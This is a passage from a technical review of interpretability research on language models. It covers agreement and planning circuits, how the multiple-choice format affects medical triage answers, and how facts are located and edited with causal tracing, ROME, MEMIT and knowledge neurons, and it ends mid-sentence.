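Samuel Marks and colleagues, who developed the method that Hanna and Mueller used, had already found SAE circuits of fewer than 250 nodes for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2B. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues traced how a subject–verb agreement circuit develops in Pythia-1B and across ten training runs of Pythia-410M. They studied neurons and attention heads rather than dictionary features.

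Their main test used pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". For the first sentence, let $G$ be the average log of the ratio between the probabilities of "is" and "are". They measured how far a set of units controls this preference in two ways:

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{G - G_{avg}}{G}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{swap}}{G - G_{partner}}$$

$G_{avg}$ is the preference after replacing the units' activations with averages. $G_{swap}$ is the preference after replacing them with the activations from the partner sentence, and $G_{partner}$ is the preference on the partner sentence.

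The final circuit in Pythia-1B has 18 neurons and one attention head. The intact model's preference was 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on the partner sentences. Averaging the circuit's activations reduced the preference from 3.48 to 0.76, a 78% drop (necessity). Swapping them with those from the partner sentences moved it to −2.29, which is 83% of the way from 3.48 to −3.48 (sufficiency).

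The swap is the stronger evidence because general damage could reduce the preference to zero, but it wouldn't produce a strong preference for the other verb. A preference of 3.48 makes the right verb about 32 times as likely as the wrong one, and at −2.29 the wrong verb is about 10 times as likely.

In this circuit, ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns. The attention head carries this information to the last position, where eight neurons affect the choice of verb. Some of these promote the correct verb and others oppose it, like the late-layer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that suppress the predicted token. A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output accounts for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement.

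Yao and colleagues chose parts of the circuit by hand, but the circuit also works on sentences they didn't use to find it. On examples from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%. It failed when they added an adverb at the end of the fragment. They suggest that the first-layer MLP constructs the information about number that this circuit transports. This is plausible, but the ablation can't confirm it because ablating the MLP damaged everything else as well.

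The models learned agreement by about step 2,000 of 143,000, when the median accuracy of the Pythia-410M runs was 96.9%. Their behaviour hardly changed after that, but the circuit changed considerably. Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject they needed to reach 50% on both measures. The number generally fell, though not smoothly, and levelled off about halfway through training. In Pythia-1B, it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The most important attention heads often changed too.

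A model can therefore keep the same grammatical ability while the number of units that produce it halves or doubles. A count of the grammatical units in a circuit describes one model at one point in training, and another model with the same ability may have a very different count.

### Multiple-choice format

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) studied how the format of a question affects medical advice. They gave three models 60 patient descriptions and asked them to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within a few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department. The models answered freely in one condition, while in the other the same text ended with four lettered options and an instruction to reply with one letter.

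The effect of the format depended on the model. Gemma 3 4B was right in 55.0% of cases with multiple choice and 71.7% with free text. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 81.7% and 71.7%. Qwen3-8B also did better with multiple choice, but the difference was not significant.

To find out whether the format disturbs how a model represents the case, the researchers tracked three medical SAE features in each model. For Gemma 3 4B, they used features from earlier work that had compared medical and non-medical exam questions in English, Spanish and French. That work had validated the features in three ways:

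- On ordinary medical text, their strongest activations were on clinical words.
- Ablating them substantially lowered accuracy on medical questions in all three languages but left accuracy on non-medical questions unchanged.
- They were also active on medical text without multiple-choice options, so they were not detectors for the exam format.

The second check controls well for general damage. The features for the other two models had less supporting evidence. The researchers chose them by comparing the 60 free-text prompts with 30 everyday questions, such as how often to feed a puppy.

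The medical features almost always peaked on the patient's description in both formats, while the random features used for comparison tended to peak on the added options and instructions. The medical features' consistent peak is only weak evidence that the format leaves them undisturbed. These models process text from left to right, so options at the end can't affect activations on earlier words. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this and confirm that random features were just as stable on the description. To test for a disturbance, they would have to put the instructions first, which they did only in a separate test where they predicted which cases would switch between right and wrong.

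The formats differed more at the last token of the prompt, just before the model outputs a letter. The three medical features were inactive there in all 60 cases, in every model. In the two Gemma models, features that activate most strongly on the options or instructions made up over 91% of the total absolute direct contribution to the letters' logits.

Medical information may still be present at that token. For Gemma 3 12B, the researchers used a second tool that turns activations into written descriptions. At the last token, every description was mainly about the multiple-choice format but also mentioned medical content. A feature that peaks on an option such as "Go to the ER now" could also represent urgency rather than format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say they don't know what these features represent beyond where they peak.

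They also trained a simple classifier to tell emergencies from other cases using the SAE activations. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random emergency above a random non-emergency, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Model | On the description, multiple choice / free text | At the last token, multiple choice / free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
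| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.49 |

The scores fall at the last token in both formats, so the multiple-choice format can't be the reason. Qwen3-8B still chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases, although the classifier did no better than chance. The model must therefore use information about urgency that the classifier missed, such as information in another layer or in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

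The interventions on format features were inconclusive. In Gemma 3 4B, ablating the three features most closely aligned with the difference between formats, or steering against that difference, changed at most two of the 60 answers. But the interventions were small. The ablation removed a vector with about 0.4% of the residual stream's length on an average token, so it may have been too weak to change the answer.

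Changing the prompt gave clearer results. When the researchers shuffled which letter went with which recommendation, the accuracy of the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text score. This suggests that most of its problem was in turning a recommendation into a letter. Shuffling made little difference to the other two models. The study locates the format effect near the choice of answer, at least for Gemma 3 4B, but doesn't show which features cause it.

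### Planned words at line breaks

Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on the features for planned rhyme words, such as "rabbit", that are active on the line break when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet. The model then ended the second line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it to fit.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for similar planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14B model reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Its graph has features for "accountant" on the word "is", before the model produces "an".

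Ablating these planning features made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", the more common choice. As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed random features that were active on the same token. Ablating these sometimes made the models worse too, but amplifying them didn't help, so the improvement from amplifying the planning features is better evidence of their role than the loss from ablating them.

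The planning features had a much weaker effect when all other features were frozen. They work partly through non-semantic features that promote "a" or "an".

The planning features carried only a small share of the graph's influence. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest runs through features that promote both articles because an article is due. If so, non-semantic features would dominate by influence, even though a semantic feature helps decide between "a" and "an".

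For couplets, they identified three kinds of non-semantic feature. End-of-line features fire just before a line break, near-end features fire two to four tokens before one, and rhyme features respond to sounds such as "-ayed". They changed each kind in couplets that the model had originally rhymed correctly:

| Features | Where | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-line | during the second line | × 5 | the line ends early |
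| End-of-line | after the second line's rhyme | × −5 | the line continues |
| End-of-line | end of the first line | × −5 | under 20% of couplets rhyme |
| Near-end | during the second line | × 5 | the rhyme comes over two tokens early |
| Near-end | during the second line | × −5 | under 20% of couplets rhyme |
| Rhyme | end of the first line | old sound × −3, new sound × 7 | about 40% rhyme with the new sound |

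The last row is for the 8B and 14B models, and the loss of rhyme in the other rows is for all models above 0.6B. General damage to the models is unlikely to explain these results, because the text stayed fluent when the models stopped rhyming, and amplifying the same features moved the line break or the rhyme forward. The 40% rate for new rhymes is also fairly high, since even the 14B model normally rhymes only about 60% of the time.

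The near-end features seem to work by making the model attend to the end of the first line, where it can find the sound it has to match. When Hanna and Ameisen redirected just five attention heads away from that position, rhyming fell substantially, though less than when they suppressed the near-end features. An attribution graph would not show this effect because it keeps attention fixed.

End-of-line features and rhyme features can be active on the same token at the end of the first line. Suppressing the end-of-line features stops the model from rhyming, while changing the rhyme features makes it rhyme with a different sound. This is further evidence that the token where a feature fires isn't enough to determine what the feature represents. For example, the label "active at the end of a line" would fit both kinds of feature but wouldn't distinguish them.

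Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the Qwen models word the rest of a line to lead up to its rhyme, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. They steered a model towards a new rhyme as it wrote the second line, then removed the last word and had the steered model complete the line again. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme than when it completed its original line under the same steering. The wording of the new line had changed, but not in a way that made the rhyme more likely.

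The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", were active shortly before the model wrote it. Amplifying such features in the openings of children's stories sometimes produced a whole phrase, such as "in the night". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the continuations were coherent, contained the word and had wording that prepared for it.

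## Where does the fact sit in a factual circuit?

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model needs two facts that aren't in the prompt: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The attribution graph for this prompt has features for Dallas, Texas and Austin, but no single feature represents either fact. The closest thing to a fact in the graph is an arrow between two features, and an arrow can stand for a lot of computation that the graph doesn't show.

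### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues' graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main branches. In one, Dallas features activate Texas features. In the other, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The branches meet at the "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin".

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features by setting their activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Constrained patching guarantees some of these effects, so the researchers give more weight to changes in the model's output.

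The best evidence of that kind comes from inhibiting the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activating California features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". Nothing in the prompt connects Dallas with Sacramento, so the model must have used the California features to find the capital. Swapping in a place that isn't a US state sometimes took much stronger activation, perhaps because features for those places fit less naturally into a circuit about states.

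Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, had looked for the same kind of hidden step with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They call the unstated link the bridge entity. It is Stevie Wonder in this prompt and Texas in the Dallas prompt.

A model can also skip the bridge. The Gemma-2-2B graph that Lindsey and colleagues describe in their joint review has shortcuts from Dallas to Austin, as mentioned earlier, and Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines the two routes. An invented "say Austin" feature shows why this matters. It is active only if its total input exceeds 5, and it receives 3 from Texas, 4 from "say a capital" and, if there is a shortcut, 2 directly from Dallas:

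| | Input without the shortcut | Activation | Input with the shortcut | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | 9 |
| Texas removed | 4 | 0 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 |

Removing Texas turns off the feature unless the shortcut keeps it active. With the shortcut, the model may still answer "Austin" without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so a correct answer doesn't show which facts the model used.

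In this example, the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas corresponds to the 3 that Texas contributes. In a real graph, that 3 would be the weight of an arrow.

### Causal tracing and weight editing

Before attribution graphs, researchers looked for facts by damaging a model's input and repairing one part of its computation at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, called this causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle", the method has three runs:

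1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its activations.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one activation to its normal value, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single residual-stream vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

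Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar tendency toward earlier layers in a toy model, where the first of two MLPs had the higher score, though two layers are limited evidence of a pattern.

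To test their proposal, Meng and colleagues tried to change a fact by editing one MLP layer. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the layer's output matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k_*$ represents the subject, averaged over several contexts. They then search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and update the matrix to

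$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Here $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the update disturbs other memories as little as possible. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ has length 1, the output for any other key $k$ changes by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\,(k_*^{T}k)$$

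A subject whose key has an overlap of 0.3 with $k_*$ receives 30% of the change, and one whose key is orthogonal to $k_*$ receives none. Editing a fact about the Space Needle can therefore also alter the model's answers about similar landmarks.

They tested this with false facts such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table gives the percentage of successful cases in GPT-2 XL:

| | New answer beats the old one | Same, with the prompt reworded | Related subjects keep the right answer |
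|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, as causal tracing had suggested. But an edit shows only that changing a layer's weights can change the answer, and researchers dispute whether it also shows where the old answer was stored.

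The edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change what it predicts after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". A successful edit therefore changes how the model gets from one subject to an answer, which is less than a person would mean by changing a fact.

ROME changes one fact in one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers and can make about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. Damage still accumulates when edits are made one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested both methods on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The score for related facts declined steadily with both, although the model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with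 ROME as with MEMIT. Facts in these weights evidently overlap too much to be changed independently.

### Enrichment, relation and extraction

Causal tracing identifies activations that matter, but it doesn't explain how the model selects one fact about a subject from the many it encodes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, it uses about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple". The paper describes recall in three steps.

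Early MLPs first add information about many of the subject's attributes at the last token of its name, whatever the prompt asks for. To measure this, Geva and colleagues converted the vector at that position into a score for every token in the vocabulary and took the top 50. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In later layers, close to half of the top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention output cut it by less than 30%.

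The model also moves information about the relation, such as "is owned by", to the last position. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the words outside the subject, the probability of the answer fell by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, but this drop occurred in higher layers, which suggests that the relation arrives first.

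Finally, the last position extracts the right attribute from the enriched subject, mostly through attention. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer promoted the model's final answer above every other token at the last position, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads do more than copy the subject's strongest attribute.

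Some of the heads seem to store facts. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, the top ten results of mapping a subject token through a head's weights included the answer. But these measurements rely on translating internal vectors into words, and Geva and colleagues warn that the translation is only approximate, especially in early layers.

### What changed in the picture

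Meng and colleagues originally proposed that a fact is stored in the middle-layer MLPs, at the end of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues extended this account to include the early MLPs and the attention heads that extract the answer. The Dallas graph also shows that one answer can depend on several associations, with a shortcut that partly duplicates them. Asking which single layer holds the answer therefore makes little sense for this prompt.

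The three steps have rough counterparts in the Dallas graph. Going from Dallas to Texas resembles enrichment, "capital" and "say a capital" supply the relation, and the step to "say Austin" resembles extraction. Geva and colleagues attribute most extraction to attention, but the graph represents it with "say Austin" features, which are part of the MLP computation.

Part of this difference comes from the method. Features in an attribution graph replace MLPs, so attention heads have no nodes. If a head's weights map Texas to Austin, that fact appears only as a strong arrow from a Texas feature to a "say Austin" feature. The arrow would look the same if the head had only copied information. The features in a graph can therefore leave out knowledge stored in attention.

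The graph also doesn't show why a head attended to Dallas. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding those interactions to the graph.

### Editing one fact and comparing the graphs

Circuit-Diff (Friedman and Song, September 2026) compares attribution graphs from before and after a model is edited, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. To decide where to edit, Friedman and Song repeated causal tracing on Gemma-2-2B. They found that the MLPs' advantage over attention was clearest in layers 3 to 10, and applied MEMIT to those layers. Both graphs use the same CLT, trained on the unedited model, so that each feature in one graph can be matched to the same feature in the other.

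For a feature at a given position, let $a$ be its activation and $I$ its influence, measured on "Paris" before the edit and on "Rome" after it. The comparison uses

$$\delta = \frac{a_{after} - a_{before}}{\max(a_{after},\, a_{before})}, \qquad \text{score} = |\delta| \cdot |I_{after} - I_{before}|$$

A feature that was inactive before the edit and active after it has $\delta = 1$ and counts as having appeared, while one that the edit made inactive has $\delta = -1$ and counts as having disappeared. If a feature's activation rises from 4 to 6 and its influence from 0.01 to 0.03, $\delta$ is 0.33 and the score is about 0.007.

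The raw comparison was almost useless for finding a fact. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited model's graph were new (gained), and 27.2% of those in the original graph had disappeared (lost). Friedman and Song therefore also ran both models on control prompts about other subjects that share the old answer, such as other sights in Paris, which the edit shouldn't affect. They kept only nodes in the main graphs whose change was larger than 99% of the node changes on the control prompts. This left 14.0% of nodes on the gained side and 3.2% on the lost side. The gained nodes that remained were two to three times as common among the most influential nodes as expected by chance.

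The earlier comparison between ranking by difference and ranking by influence, for the top 5% of nodes across 24 edits, didn't apply this control. The table adds the results with it, again as changes in the answer's logit relative to the average logit:

| Goal | Control applied | Ranked by difference | Ranked by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer | no | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Raise the new answer | yes | +8.16 | +4.94 |
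| Lower the old answer | no | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer | yes | −24.8 | −35.3 |

With the control applied, ranking by difference keeps its advantage for the new answer but does worse than ranking by influence for the old one. So for the fact the model originally learned, editing and comparing gained little over reading the first graph.

The positions of the changed nodes are more informative. In the Eiffel Tower case, the nodes that disappeared were mostly at the last token in layers 15 to 25, where the model prepares its answer, and on the words "in the". The nodes that appeared were mostly at the end of the subject's name in layers 7 to 10, and at the last token in late layers. Two other edits had the same layout. When Friedman and Song changed the religion associated with the Taj Mahal from Islam to Christianity, a feature promoting "Shah" and "Allah" disappeared, and one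 promoting "Protestant" and "churches" appeared. When they changed the developer of the Pentium II from Intel to Microsoft, a feature for text about processors disappeared, and one for documentation of a Microsoft database language appeared.

The early band is where MEMIT writes its changes, so it shows where the edit put the new fact, not necessarily where the model kept the original one. The late nodes that disappeared belong to the original circuit, but they may only pass on an answer that earlier layers retrieved.

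The CLT used to measure the edit also fits the edited model less well. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, which means that much more of the attribution passed through error nodes. The completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on the control prompts. Training the CLT further on the edited model barely helped. With ten edits in one model instead of one, the replacement score on edited prompts fell from 0.47 to 0.36.

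This damage also weakens the control. Some features may appear only because the CLT is reading activations unlike those it was trained on. The control prompts can't filter out these features, because the CLT still works on those prompts. Applying the same edit with two methods, such as MEMIT and fine-tuning, could help, since features that changed under both would be less likely to come from how one method writes to the weights.

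### Facts that change with the year

Some facts need a date as well as a subject and a relation. The answer to "who is the president?" depends on the year, and training data contain many answers that were once correct. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, September 2026) examines which features help a model choose the right answer. The experiments mainly use Gemma-2-2B and per-layer transcoders.

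They built graphs for questions about sport, politics and culture from 2020 to 2024, and looked only at features on the tokens of the year, as in "In 2020". They then compared the graphs to see which features recurred:

| Type | How they found it | Layers in Gemma-2-2B | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared across years | present in the graphs for every year | 4 to 7 | "four-digit numbers representing years" |
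| Specific to one year | present in the graphs for that year | 4 and above | features for 2020 but not 2024 |
| Specific to a year and linked to its events | year-specific, with a label that names a topic | 4 and above, most notably 14 | "coronavirus pandemic" |

The shared features are mostly non-semantic, since they respond to the form of a year. The features for events are semantic and appear as early as layer 4, where one has a label about politicians and celebrities. This is earlier than Govindan and colleagues expected, and it means that the model represents the form of a date and its associations in some of the same layers.

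Labels alone would be weak evidence that the features are linked to events, so they also tested the features on names of people, places and events from particular years. Several features in Gemma-2-2B were active on names from the matching period and inactive on unrelated ones. Qwen3-4B had similar features, mainly in layers 10, 11, 15 and 16, but Llama 3.2 1B showed the pattern only to a limited extent. Gemma and Qwen also seemed to use these features differently. The strongest ones had positive weights in Gemma and negative weights in Qwen, which might mean that Gemma adds the right period while Qwen removes the wrong ones.

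To test the 31 shared features, Govindan and colleagues replaced each activation $n$ with $-2(n + 1)$, so a feature at 3 would go to −8. When asked about 2020, Gemma normally gave its answer for that year a probability 0.052 higher than its answer for the present. After the change, the probability of the 2020 answer was 0.035 lower than that of the present answer. Changing 31 random features had almost no effect on this difference.

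Changing the shared features lowered the model's agreement with the expected answers for 2020 from 0.908 to 0.381, on a scale from 0 to 1. This was below the 0.514 it reached when the question gave no fixed year, and answers that fit neither 2020 nor the present became more likely, so the model didn't simply fall back on its answer for the present. The random changes also lowered the score, to 0.736, so some of the loss was general damage. But changing the shared features had no overall effect on arithmetic and common-sense questions in Gemma or Llama, though it had a large effect in Qwen.

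Amplifying the year-specific features worked less well. When a question asked about the present, amplifying about 40 features for 2020 raised agreement with the 2020 answers from 0.071 to 0.177, compared with 0.351 when the question included the year. For 2024, the score rose only from 0.081 to 0.093. Govindan and colleagues suggest that the original wording still pointed to the present, and that their method didn't change how attention used the new information about the year.

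These results fit the idea that year features help select among answers the model has already learned. A feature that detects four-digit years doesn't contain a president's name, but without that feature the model may name the wrong president. The pandemic feature is harder to classify, because the model must have learned in training to associate "2020" with a virus.

### What one prompt can show

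The circuits for Dallas and the Eiffel Tower each come from one wording of one question. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces", meaning records of what the model did on one occasion. A trace can show how the model reached "Austin", but not how it stores capitals or facts in general.

The temporal study goes further by keeping only features that recur across many prompts. Patel and colleagues similarly found features for the unstated state or country in nearly all of their pipeline's graphs about capitals, so the step through Texas isn't limited to one prompt. But this recurrence shows only that the model often uses the same features for the same kind of question.

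A few more prompts would test how general the link between Texas and Austin is:

| Prompt | What it would test |
|---|---|
| "The capital of Texas is" | whether the link works without Dallas |
| "The Texas legislature meets in" | whether it works without the word "capital" |
| "Austin is the capital of" | whether it works in reverse |

If the same Texas features led to the same "say Austin" features in the first two prompts, the link would be a good candidate for a stored association. Weight-editing results suggest that the reversed prompt would depend on different weights, even though a person would say it asks about the same fact.

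## Do non-semantic features store knowledge or route information?

The link from Texas to Austin is a good candidate for storage, because the prompt doesn't contain it and the model must have learned it in training. The role of a feature for a preposition, a line ending or a type of next token is less clear. Such a feature might also store information, for example about which word usually comes next. Or it might only route information, by affecting what the model moves or uses while other features supply the answer. There is evidence for both, and researchers disagree about whether anything stored in an MLP counts as knowledge.

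### MLPs as memories

The case for storage starts from the structure of the MLP. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the MLP, without its bias terms, as

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Each neuron has a key $k_i$, which determines which inputs activate it, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation $m_i$. A transcoder has the same form, with a feature's encoder vector as the key and its decoder vector as the value. Every feature therefore adds a learned vector to the output, even if only a comma activates it.

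Geva and colleagues give the example of a key that responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a". Its value promotes "while". This counts as storage because the prompt doesn't contain "while", even though the trigger is partly grammatical.

To find out what real keys respond to, experts examined ten keys sampled from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They looked for patterns in the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each key most, and found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. In layers 10 to 16, more of them were semantic, such as television shows. Some patterns were both shallow and semantic. For example, one key in layer 6 responds to military texts that end in "base" or "bases".

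Geva and colleagues then worked out which token each value promotes most, and compared it with the token that followed the key's strongest example in the training text. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose, reaching 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times higher than chance. Some of the clearest matches complete a phrase:

| Text so far | Word the value promotes | Share of the key's 50 strongest examples where that word comes next |
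|---|---|---|
| "owing in large" | "part" | 92% |
| "one ship of the" | "line" | 84% |
| "bees and wasps resemble" | "each" | 68% |

The model had to learn that "part" follows "in large," even though this is a matter of phrasing rather than fact. The "say 'the basis of'" feature in Gemma-2-2B seems to store the same kind of association.

These examples are far from typical, since they come from the 100 values with the most confident predictions. For 54 of those 100 values, the predicted word followed none of the key's 50 strongest examples. Also, a single memory usually doesn't determine the layer's output. On a typical input, 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons were active, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every one of its values.

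The evidence is weakest in early layers, which contain many token and punctuation features. The experts could identify what activates a key in these layers, but the values didn't translate into sensible next words. Geva and colleagues suggest that early layers may represent information in a different form from the output. An early value could then store an association that only later layers use, or it could have some other function.

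### Is a stored pattern knowledge?

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues extended the memory idea by arguing that a fact such as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" depends on a few MLP neurons, usually two to five, which they called knowledge neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested this by applying the same neuron search to grammar. If the search finds neurons for grammar just as easily, then finding neurons for a fact doesn't show that they contain anything specifically factual.

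The main test used BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. For example, in the sentence "Carl cures those horses", the model has to give "those" a higher probability than "that". The search scores each neuron's contribution to the right word, which is in effect how much the word's probability falls when the neuron's activation goes from its normal value to zero.

Niu and colleagues found one neuron for singular and another for plural. Their search picked out the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of nouns paired with "this" and 75% of nouns paired with "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "several" less likely and most singular words more likely.

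It also made "scattered" less likely. That word doesn't require a plural noun, as "scattered rioting" shows, but it often comes before one. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

The effects were also small. Suppressing the neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong word. Editing knowledge neurons did not work much better for facts. In an earlier evaluation, it changed the answer in only 1.7% to 47.9% of cases.

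Niu and colleagues also used ROME, the weight-editing method described earlier, to make GPT-2 XL write "is" instead of "are" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". The edit worked for "the authors", but the model still wrote "are" after "The pilots near the dancers". An edit to a fact was just as narrow. After they edited the model to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

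They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, and that grammar and facts may depend on the same mechanism. On this view, semantic and non-semantic features differ only in degree. The key for military texts ending in "base" fits this view well, because its pattern combines a topic with a word.

But their conclusion depends on a demanding standard for knowledge, under which a person who knows that dentists treat toothaches also knows that they treat tooth pain. Storage requires only an association that the model learned in training, and both "toothache, dentist" and "the authors, are" qualify. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against calling these associations knowledge than against saying that the model stores them.

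The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about layers. Geva and colleagues sorted neurons by what activates them and found shallow patterns mainly in the lower half of the layers. Niu and colleagues found the neurons for grammar and for facts in the same top layers, but they selected neurons for their effect on the output, which probably favours late layers. Both results fit the finding that late layers contain output features of both kinds.

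*Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the knowledge-neuron thesis also leaves out attention and may be too rigid in assigning each fact to a few neurons.

### What a successful edit shows

Successful edits with ROME and its successor MEMIT are often taken as evidence that middle-layer MLPs store facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work best where the facts seem to be. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much each layer mattered in causal tracing, then edited the fact in different layers and scored the result as

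$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{after} - p_{before}}{1 - p_{before}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises that probability from 0.10 to 0.91, the score is 0.81/0.90 = 0.9.

Edits did not work better where tracing found the fact. In layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit scores was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

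One reason may be that ROME almost always succeeded, which left little variation to predict within a layer. Its average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, the layers where tracing shows the model carrying information about a fact need not be the layers where an edit can change the answer.

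Wang and Veitch (2025) give an even clearer warning in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, though their example concerns truthfulness and attention heads rather than facts and MLPs. Earlier work had selected 16 of the 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model because their activity distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same to random heads was much less effective.

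Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the selected heads and the random ones both did about as well as fine-tuning all the heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each about as effective, though none had stood out in the original selection. A well-optimised edit can evidently produce a behaviour from many places, so its success is weak evidence of where the behaviour normally comes from.

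For facts, there is direct evidence that an edit can leave the old answer in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero. They used one mask for thousands of different edits, so it couldn't contain the answer to each question. They then tested it on edits it hadn't been trained on:

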